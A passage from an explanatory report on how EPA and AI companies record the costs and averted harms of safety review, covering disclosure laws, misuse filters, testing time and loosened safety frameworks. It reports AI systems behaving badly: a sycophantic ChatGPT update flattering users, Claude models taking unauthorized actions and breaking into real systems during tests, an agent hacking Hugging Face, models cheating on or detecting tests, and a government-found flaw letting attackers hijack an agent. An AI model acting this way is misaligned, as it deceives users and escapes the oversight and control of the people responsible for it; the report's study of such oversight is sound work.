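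Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), two economists at Resources for the Future, answered the agency point by point in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They argue that EPA had never relied on single figures alone. Its software has long produced ranges as well, and outside scientists have reviewed the methods many times. Bryan Hubbell has a personal stake in the argument because he led the EPA team that developed the software. But anyone can check the point about ranges, and it largely answers the complaint, since EPA can print the range if a single number looks too exact.

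Hubbell and Krupnick also ask why EPA didn't apply the same standard to costs. Cost estimates are uncertain too, because companies often find cheaper ways to comply than anyone predicted. EPA discusses this in six lines of its analysis of the gas turbine rule and concludes that the rule's costs "may be overestimates". It gives a range of costs, but the range reflects uncertainty about how many turbines companies might build, not about the cost of each one. If EPA had consistently kept uncertain estimates out of its totals, it would have left out the costs as well.

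EPA has a stronger case when it questions the benefit of cleaning air that already meets the national standard. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard is a policy choice and that most of the evidence shows harm below it, but they accept that there is less evidence at very low levels of pollution. EPA used to report the benefits of reducing pollution above the standard and below it separately, so that sceptical readers could ignore the second figure.

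Another dispute is over side benefits. A rule aimed at mercury may also cut soot, and most of its estimated benefit may come from the soot reduction. EPA thinks counting side benefits makes rules look better than they are. Hubbell and Krupnick compare such rules to the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. Whether a law on mercury should be used to control soot is a fair legal question, but the answer doesn't change whether a rule reduces the soot people breathe.

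The last objection is to putting a price on a life. Economists base that price on what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If 100,000 people pay an average of $10 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they pay $1 million to prevent one death. Many readers find this distasteful, and EPA says it lacks the confidence to use such figures. But an agency can estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent without giving them a dollar value. When EPA tightened the national limit on soot in 2024, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 9, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. It put the net benefit at up to $46 billion that year, with as much as $77 of benefit for each $1 spent. Those two figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 for each death prevented. Readers need both the cost and the number of deaths prevented to judge whether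 the rule is worth it.

Leaving out a rule's benefits can reverse the conclusion about whether to repeal it. Hubbell and Krupnick cite an earlier Resources for the Future study of rules that the first Trump administration was considering for repeal. Repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas wells looked sensible when only the savings to industry were counted, but would leave the country worse off once the lost benefits were included.

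Since January 2026 EPA has repealed much larger rules, ending greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February and for power plants in September. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that the extra soot and ozone from these repeals, together with a further weakening of vehicle standards that EPA has announced, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For the power plant repeal, the lost health benefits are more than twice the savings that EPA estimates. These results depend on the group's own models of car sales, electricity and air quality, and Hubbell is again a co-author. Even so, the health estimate for the power plant repeal would have to be more than double the true figure for that repeal to break even, without counting any damage from climate change.

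The new accounting probably didn't cause these repeals. EPA had already left some benefits out of its analyses in 2019 and 2020, under the first Trump administration, and put them back under President Biden. That looks more like governments choosing the accounting to suit their policy than the reverse. Leaving out the figures may still matter, because it makes a repeal easier to defend in public and means opponents have to produce their own estimates.

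A federal appeals court upheld the 2024 soot limit in June 2026, and another court then gave EPA until 6 February 2027 to decide which areas meet it (Jones 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). American law forbids EPA to consider cost when it sets national air quality limits like this one, so a cost-only analysis has no legal weight in that decision. Congress has given few other rules the same protection.

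## What do AI companies have to record about safety review?

American AI companies mostly review their own models and decide when to release them. No agency works to a deadline like the FDA's, so nobody has to explain a late review to Congress. But the companies do have to report on their models' dangers, under laws and promises that nearly all date from 2025 or 2026.

### From training to release

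Safety review matters most for frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. Developers first pretrain these models to predict huge amounts of text, then train them to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

Staff then test, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. The more dangerous its abilities, the more safeguards it needs. One common safeguard is a misuse filter, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Another is security around the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter.

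A company publishes a policy, called a safety framework, that sets out which tests and safeguards a model needs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Outside testers may also try to get past the safeguards. Senior executives then decide whether to release the model, usually on the advice of an internal safety team, and the company publishes a system card describing the tests and their results.

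A drug reviewer who finds a serious problem sends the application back, which leaves a record. An AI safety review more often ends in a repair. If a tester finds a way past the model's filter, engineers fix the filter and the model comes out a little later, or even on time. Outsiders learn about the problem only if somebody chooses to mention it.

### Nobody has to count the delay

No law or published company policy appears to require an AI developer to record how long safety review delayed a model. The main rules are a California law, a European code of practice and an agreement with the White House, which all deal with what a company does about risk. The nuclear and environmental statutes, by contrast, require agencies to explain their delays.

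Outsiders can't work out the delay either. The FDA's clock starts on a date that both the agency and the drug company know. For an AI model, the release date is public, but only the company knows when it could have released the model without the review.

A company still sees what a safety review costs it. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month. A three-week review then holds back roughly $350 million in revenue, although some of those customers will buy later. A finance department can calculate that figure in an afternoon, but nobody can calculate the losses from cyberattacks that the review prevented. So a company can have a one-sided record even if no law requires reporting, much as hospitals logged late operations out of management habit.

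### What California and Europe ask for

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it lets public bodies check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

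Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. These summaries could include a lot about problems the review caught, but the law doesn't require a count of those problems.

Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt.

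That part has an exception for tests designed to provoke the deception. A developer has to file an incident report if a model evades its monitors in ordinary use, but not if a tester catches it doing so during such a test. The exception is sensible, because without it a company could avoid reports by running gentler tests. But it also keeps many of the review's most important findings out of the incident record.

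The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, including the reasons they consider its risks acceptable. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The theft of a model's weights can count as a serious incident before anyone has misused them. The code mentions near misses, but only as background to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

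Like the American nuclear regulator's reports on abnormal occurrences, these incident reports mainly record harms that safety review missed. A company that found a dangerous flaw and fixed it before release has no incident to report, and neither does a company whose model never had the flaw.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law that would go further. It would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. Evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company and judge whether its controls are adequate. They would see many problems that staff catch and fix but that incident reports alone would miss.

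### Dates for hiring auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general. The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to bring in outside evaluators, and to have an independent board committee read internal progress reports on the company's controls. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

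The companies have since agreed to dates, with SpaceX taking the place of xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

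A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone has reported a finding. Ontario's reporting rule for surgical checklists had the same gap. It's too early to say whether the accord will work out the same way, because the auditors haven't started and a board committee could easily ask them to list the problems they find and what becomes of each.

### The same model with and without a filter

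Misuse filters have the clearest published figures because a company can run the same model with the filter on and with it off. Engineers can therefore observe at least part of what would have happened without the filter.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested filters that it calls constitutional classifiers against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to trick a Claude model into giving dangerous answers. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

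Anthropic also published the filters' downsides. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. An early prototype had refused far too many harmless questions, and Anthropic could notice and correct this because it was measuring both the filters' benefits and their downsides. A version described in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and needed much less computing.

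Similarly, system cards often report the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses alongside the share of harmful requests that it rightly refuses. A manager who wants to loosen a safeguard can see roughly what the company would give up. Reporting both is much better than keeping a delay log, and it is evidence against the idea that AI companies record only the drawbacks of safety.

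But the costs fall on real customers, while the benefit is a score against artificial attacks, so the two aren't in the same units. Of the 10,000 attempts, the filters stopped about 8,160 that would otherwise have worked. Nobody knows how many real attackers would have used such answers to hurt someone, or how many would have found the information elsewhere. Complaints also come mainly from the people who bear the costs, since a biologist who can't get an answer about a harmless virus will object and may switch to a competitor.

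### Flaws that government testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute and the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Officials wanted to understand the security risks of powerful models before the models reached the market.

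A testing agreement doesn't require anyone to publish what the testers find, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to further training of its filters or changes in how it enforced its rules. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a way around its filters that worked on many kinds of request. It redesigned the system rather than patching the gap.

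OpenAI also described two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An intruder could have combined them with a known type of attack to take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

CAISI had early access to the product, but it found these flaws by testing the version already on sale. Attackers could have exploited them for a while, and if none did, that was partly luck. In the terms used for surgical checklists, this was an interception made after the operation had started.

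Fixing these flaws delayed nothing, so a list of delays would never have included them, unlike the unmapped wetlands at Beale Air Force Base.

These accounts are better evidence of averted harm than most of what hospitals or drug regulators publish, since they identify the flaw, who found it and how it was fixed. But the companies chose which findings to describe, and the figure "more than a dozen" leaves out how serious the weaknesses were and how many remained. OpenAI might also have soon found some of them itself.

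### Advertising the cost

AI companies sometimes voluntarily disclose how safety work delays or displaces their other work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where it runs models. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pretraining researchers switched to safeguards.

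Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria, so Anthropic did have a standard for results. But the public figures mostly measure effort. They include the number of engineers reassigned but not the number of unauthorised actions the new monitoring has stopped.

The FDA has to justify its late reviews to critics of its slowness. Anthropic announced its pauses to an audience that includes people who think AI companies move too fast and who see a large cost as proof that the company is serious. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. By Prat's reasoning, if the audience admires sacrifice, recording only costs could encourage more safety work, including work that achieves very little.

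Most of the pressure on AI companies is probably still against slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the U.S. government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They know the companies from the inside, but because they were asking for government help, they had a reason to stress that their employers couldn't slow down without it.

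Investors don't always punish a delay. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the company announced it had postponed training its next model, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement, such as the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's competitors.

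Missed harms can cost a company money too. OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying its AI acted autonomously. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before it sold shares to the public.

### Six weeks or three days?

In an essay that day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided that the models needed better security and better alignment, meaning that a model reliably behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Anthropic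 will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

The next day the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published an estimate of the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, and considers this a slight underestimate. Two to three days is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

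The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have while one training run is delayed. A waiting period has more effect if a company applies it to every new model, since each wait slows the research that leads to the next model.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-week pretraining delay, once** | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
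| **14-day wait for every new model** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| **14-day wait for every new model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait for every new model** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| **60- to 90-day wait for every new model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They explain that longer waits cause less delay than expected because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

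Both sides in this case measure the pause in time. Amodei treats the six weeks as a loss to Anthropic. Lifland sees delay as a benefit because he thinks the world needs many years of slower progress to make AI safe, and he considers two or three days very little. Someone who wanted AI companies to hurry could quote the same estimate as proof that the pause was pointless.

Neither figure measures what Anthropic said the pause was for. The estimate covers when dangerous capabilities will arrive, but not how safe the models will be when they do. Anthropic hasn't published numbers for this comparison, so the ones that follow are invented. Suppose each extra day of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A postponement of two and a half days then lowers it by 0.025 points. Suppose also that the security work cuts the chance of someone stealing the weights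 from 5 percent to 4 percent, and that a theft would raise the chance of catastrophe by five points. The security work then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 points, twice as much as the postponement. If it cut the chance of theft only to 4.9 percent, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.005 points, a fifth as much as the postponement.

The benefit also depends on whether Anthropic needed the pause to do the security work. The delay added nothing if its engineers could have secured the weights just as well during pretraining, but it may account for most of the improvement if pretraining would have used the people and computers they needed.

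Outsiders can't check even how long the pause delayed Anthropic, because they don't know when it would otherwise have started. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and been due to use its computers for later training anyway, in which case the real delay could be much shorter than six weeks. Another commenter thought somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause.

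The estimate also leaves out how competitors respond. Amodei hopes that responsible practices will spread, partly because companies compete for staff who care about safety. If one competitor adopted the same security standard, that might do more good than the delay itself. But the passage StanislavKrym quotes describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and if it let a less careful company get ahead, it could make a catastrophe more likely.

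## Is safety review at AI companies wearing down?

Safety review is wearing down if AI companies test their models less than they used to, or have loosened their own rules, without deciding that the risk has fallen. A single rushed test or bad release isn't enough to show such a change over time. Companies publish few figures on either their testing or their rule changes. The fullest account of a failed review is OpenAI's own, about a ChatGPT update from April 2025.

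### An update that users liked

In April 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. On 24 April, the company began releasing a version that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

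For each update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff chatted with the new version to see how it behaved. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and usage.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The company weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the update.

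By Sunday, three days into the release, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

This is the closest known AI case to the multitask model, in which people neglect whatever can't be measured. OpenAI could put a number on how much users liked the update but not on the testers' doubts, and it acted on the number.

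The A/B test score was also misleading. The update included extra training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted the same kind of ratings. People often like replies that agree with them, so the flaw probably raised the score. Surgical delay figures don't have this problem, because harming a patient doesn't make a surgical team more punctual.

A small test can also miss harms that are rare among ChatGPT's users, who number 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose flattery leads one user in 10,000 to do something harmful. A full release would reach 50,000 such people, but a test on 20,000 users would include only about two, and both might give the model a thumbs-up.

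But OpenAI's figures measured what it would gain by launching, whereas a delay report measures how much delay a check causes. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, and the expert testers did their work before the company overruled them. So the episode is good evidence that a measured gain can outweigh an unmeasured risk in a company's decision, but not that counting delays makes reviewers hurry. Safety review didn't wear down here either, because OpenAI hadn't previously treated a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

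Eight days after the release began, OpenAI announced tighter rules. It promised to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if users like the model and the only evidence against it is testers' judgement. It also began adding tests for sycophancy. OpenAI could learn so quickly because the flaw showed within days. A flaw might not show that soon in a model that quietly helped somebody plan an attack.

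### Days instead of weeks

Complaints about short safety tests go back at least to 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to test OpenAI's newest models, while one person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. That tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its reviews more efficient.

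In the summer of 2026, some testers were getting days with a model where they once got weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan used to work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means "you have to stay on their good side".

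METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before Anthropic released it, and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

More time wouldn't have solved every problem. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test an earlier model, Mythos 5, but couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without additional hard tasks. Based partly on further evidence from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

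Harder tests are expensive to build. METR (2026) describes a test in which AI agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The agents already complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a realistic hacking test needs unpublished software flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Models also increasingly cheat on tests, or detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

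Shorter tests don't necessarily mean less testing overall if models are released more often. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 12 weeks apart. A company that releases one model a year and allows 12 weeks to test it gives testers the same total time as one that releases six models and allows two weeks for each. If each model is a small step from the last, the second schedule may be better, because testers don't wait a year between evaluations. It is worse if a danger takes two months to find, as the GPT-4 tester said some did.

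Nobody publishes the testing time for every model, so the evidence is scattered reports about different companies and different kinds of test. Most of these reports come from testers, who want more time and access. Their complaints have been consistent over three years, so something has probably changed, but the complaints don't show how fast testing time has fallen or whether it is still falling.

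### Looser promises

A company can also weaken a safety procedure by rewriting its safety framework. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't add much to the overall risk of severe harm.

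The case for the clause is that a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. That may be true for each company alone, but if several companies adopt such a clause, each can loosen its rules in response to the others. A company that used the clause would be deciding that its own share of a larger risk had become small, not that the risk had fallen, so loosening its rules would still be erosion, although it would happen in public.

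Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that the framework's third version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays this complaint and another, that Anthropic has written a second, weaker framework that sets no binding rules for its internal use of models. Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

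Anthropic has revised other parts of its framework too. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to redaction and outside review. A threshold is the level of ability at which stricter rules apply, so moving it can tighten or loosen a framework even if the safeguards stay the same.

Flexible rules let a company pause as well as go ahead. In November 2026 Anthropic held back both a training run and its releases, although on Calvin's reading it had dropped its promise to pause. But managers who want to pause now have to make the case each time, while competitors may be carrying on, whereas under the old promise managers who wanted to go ahead would have had to justify breaking it.

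### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Reading a rule narrowly can have the same effect as rewriting it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the accusation and OpenAI's response.

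OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement.

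The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped rankings for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Calvin read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI took other precautions. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and its monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited advanced capabilities to trusted users. But these measures mostly guard against people who misuse the model, while the dispute is about a model that misbehaves by itself.

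If OpenAI always meant the rule the way it now interprets it, nothing has weakened. If it chose that interpretation because the stricter one would have delayed a launch, this is a clear case of erosion. Drafts or internal messages from before the release could show which happened, and an investigator might be able to get them. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

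### Filters that never ran

Some lapses have no obvious connection to haste. Anthropic disclosed one in its August report, and *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how it happened. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside vendors vetted them poorly. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of suspicious requests.

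Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message people had sent on those platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither.

The filters had never covered that traffic, so this wasn't erosion. But it shows how easily a gap can persist when nobody records what a filter catches. A monthly count of blocked requests from those platforms would have been zero for 11 months, which might have prompted somebody to investigate.

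*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other failures that Anthropic disclosed, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that disclosed less would look safer, so we can't rank AI companies' safety by how many failures they report.

### Slowing down after accidents

Companies have also become more careful in some ways. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A month earlier, one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also delayed a release, citing safety review. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

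In three incidents, Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests because of a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents, and another in a British government test, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic changed some of its practices within a month.

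In November, Amodei announced the pretraining delay and said Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He had already defended the company's record by listing costly decisions such as strict biological filters and the delay of an earlier Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

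All this is hard to explain if safety review is getting weaker every year. But the August slowdowns followed accidents, and in the drift models an accident also restores a check for a while. A better test is whether the companies keep their new precautions through a long period without accidents, and less than four months have passed since August.

A company can also still use a model internally during a pause on releases. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or testing. The Hugging Face hack happened during a test. On this view, outside testers should start during training instead of in the last days before a launch.

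### Evaluators inside the company

Several companies have started giving evaluators earlier access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish.

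OpenAI followed in November with agreements for embedded assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Safety review may therefore be moving rather than shrinking. Counting only the days of testing before each release would show a decline but leave out the work evaluators now do between releases.

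Some critics doubt that these evaluators can hold a company to account. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Still, in May METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. This suggests that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does, but criticism doesn't give METR the power to stop a release.

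### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

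People can easily mistake a low rating for proof that safety review works. If the models are safe because they are weak, a careless review would produce the same rating as a thorough one. The rating would also stop being true as the models improved, even if nobody weakened the review.

That October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR saw much more for a deeper study in November, but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

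METR could still publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders now get a better-informed assessment than before but have to take more of it on trust.

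### Competition, tools or the record?

If tests before release have become shorter and promises looser, competition is the obvious explanation. OpenAI's clause is direct evidence for it, because OpenAI wrote competitors' behaviour into its own rules. Reports of tests shortened to meet launch dates also fit, although a company can set itself an unreasonable date without pressure from competitors.

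The events of 2026 count heavily against the possibility that companies concluded their models were less dangerous than they had feared, which would make the changes reform rather than erosion. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, OpenAI gave a model its first high rating for cybersecurity, and both companies had models break into real computer systems during tests. The companies may still have concluded that particular tests were useless, which could explain some of the cuts.

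Better testing tools probably explain part of the change. Claude read 11 months of messages from the human feedback platforms far faster than people could have. But testers still complain that they can't finish large tests before a launch, so the tools haven't made up for all the lost time. They also don't remove the slow parts of the work, such as inventing tasks that a new model can't already do.

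It is much harder to tell whether one-sided records play any part. Executives may well see how much revenue they lose while a model waits for review, but no outsider knows whether that figure has ever led them to shorten a test. The figure would also matter most at a company under heavy competition, so short tests and narrow readings of the rules could result from either the competition or the records. Comparing companies would help only if some kept such figures and others didn't, and no company has published whether it does.

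## Can averted harms be counted and reported honestly?

The obvious way to fix a report that lists only a rule's costs is to add the harms the rule averted, but someone has to count them. Serious harms are rare, so a drop in them is hard to detect. The people who know most about what a check catches usually run it, and they have reasons to make it look good.

### Ninety-four thousand patients

The check in the opening example cut serious harms from 10 to 5 in every 10,000 cases. To show this, researchers would compare cases with the check and cases without it. By convention, they want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and only a 5 percent chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of cases they need in each group is

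$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. With $p_1=0.001$ and $p_2=0.0005$,

$$n=\frac{7.84\times0.00149875}{0.00000025}\approx 47{,}000$$

In groups of that size, the researchers would expect 47 harms without the check and 23 or 24 with it. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by about 8.4, so the expected gap is 2.8 times that amount. A gap of 1.96 times that amount would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the rest is a margin in case chance makes the observed gap smaller than expected.

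A hospital with 10,000 operations a year would need more than nine years to treat both groups. Detecting a smaller benefit takes far more cases, about 1.5 million in each group for a fall from 10 harms to 9. If a hospital shortens a check and finds no significant change in harm the next year, it has learned almost nothing, because it would probably have found no significant change even if shortening the check was dangerous.

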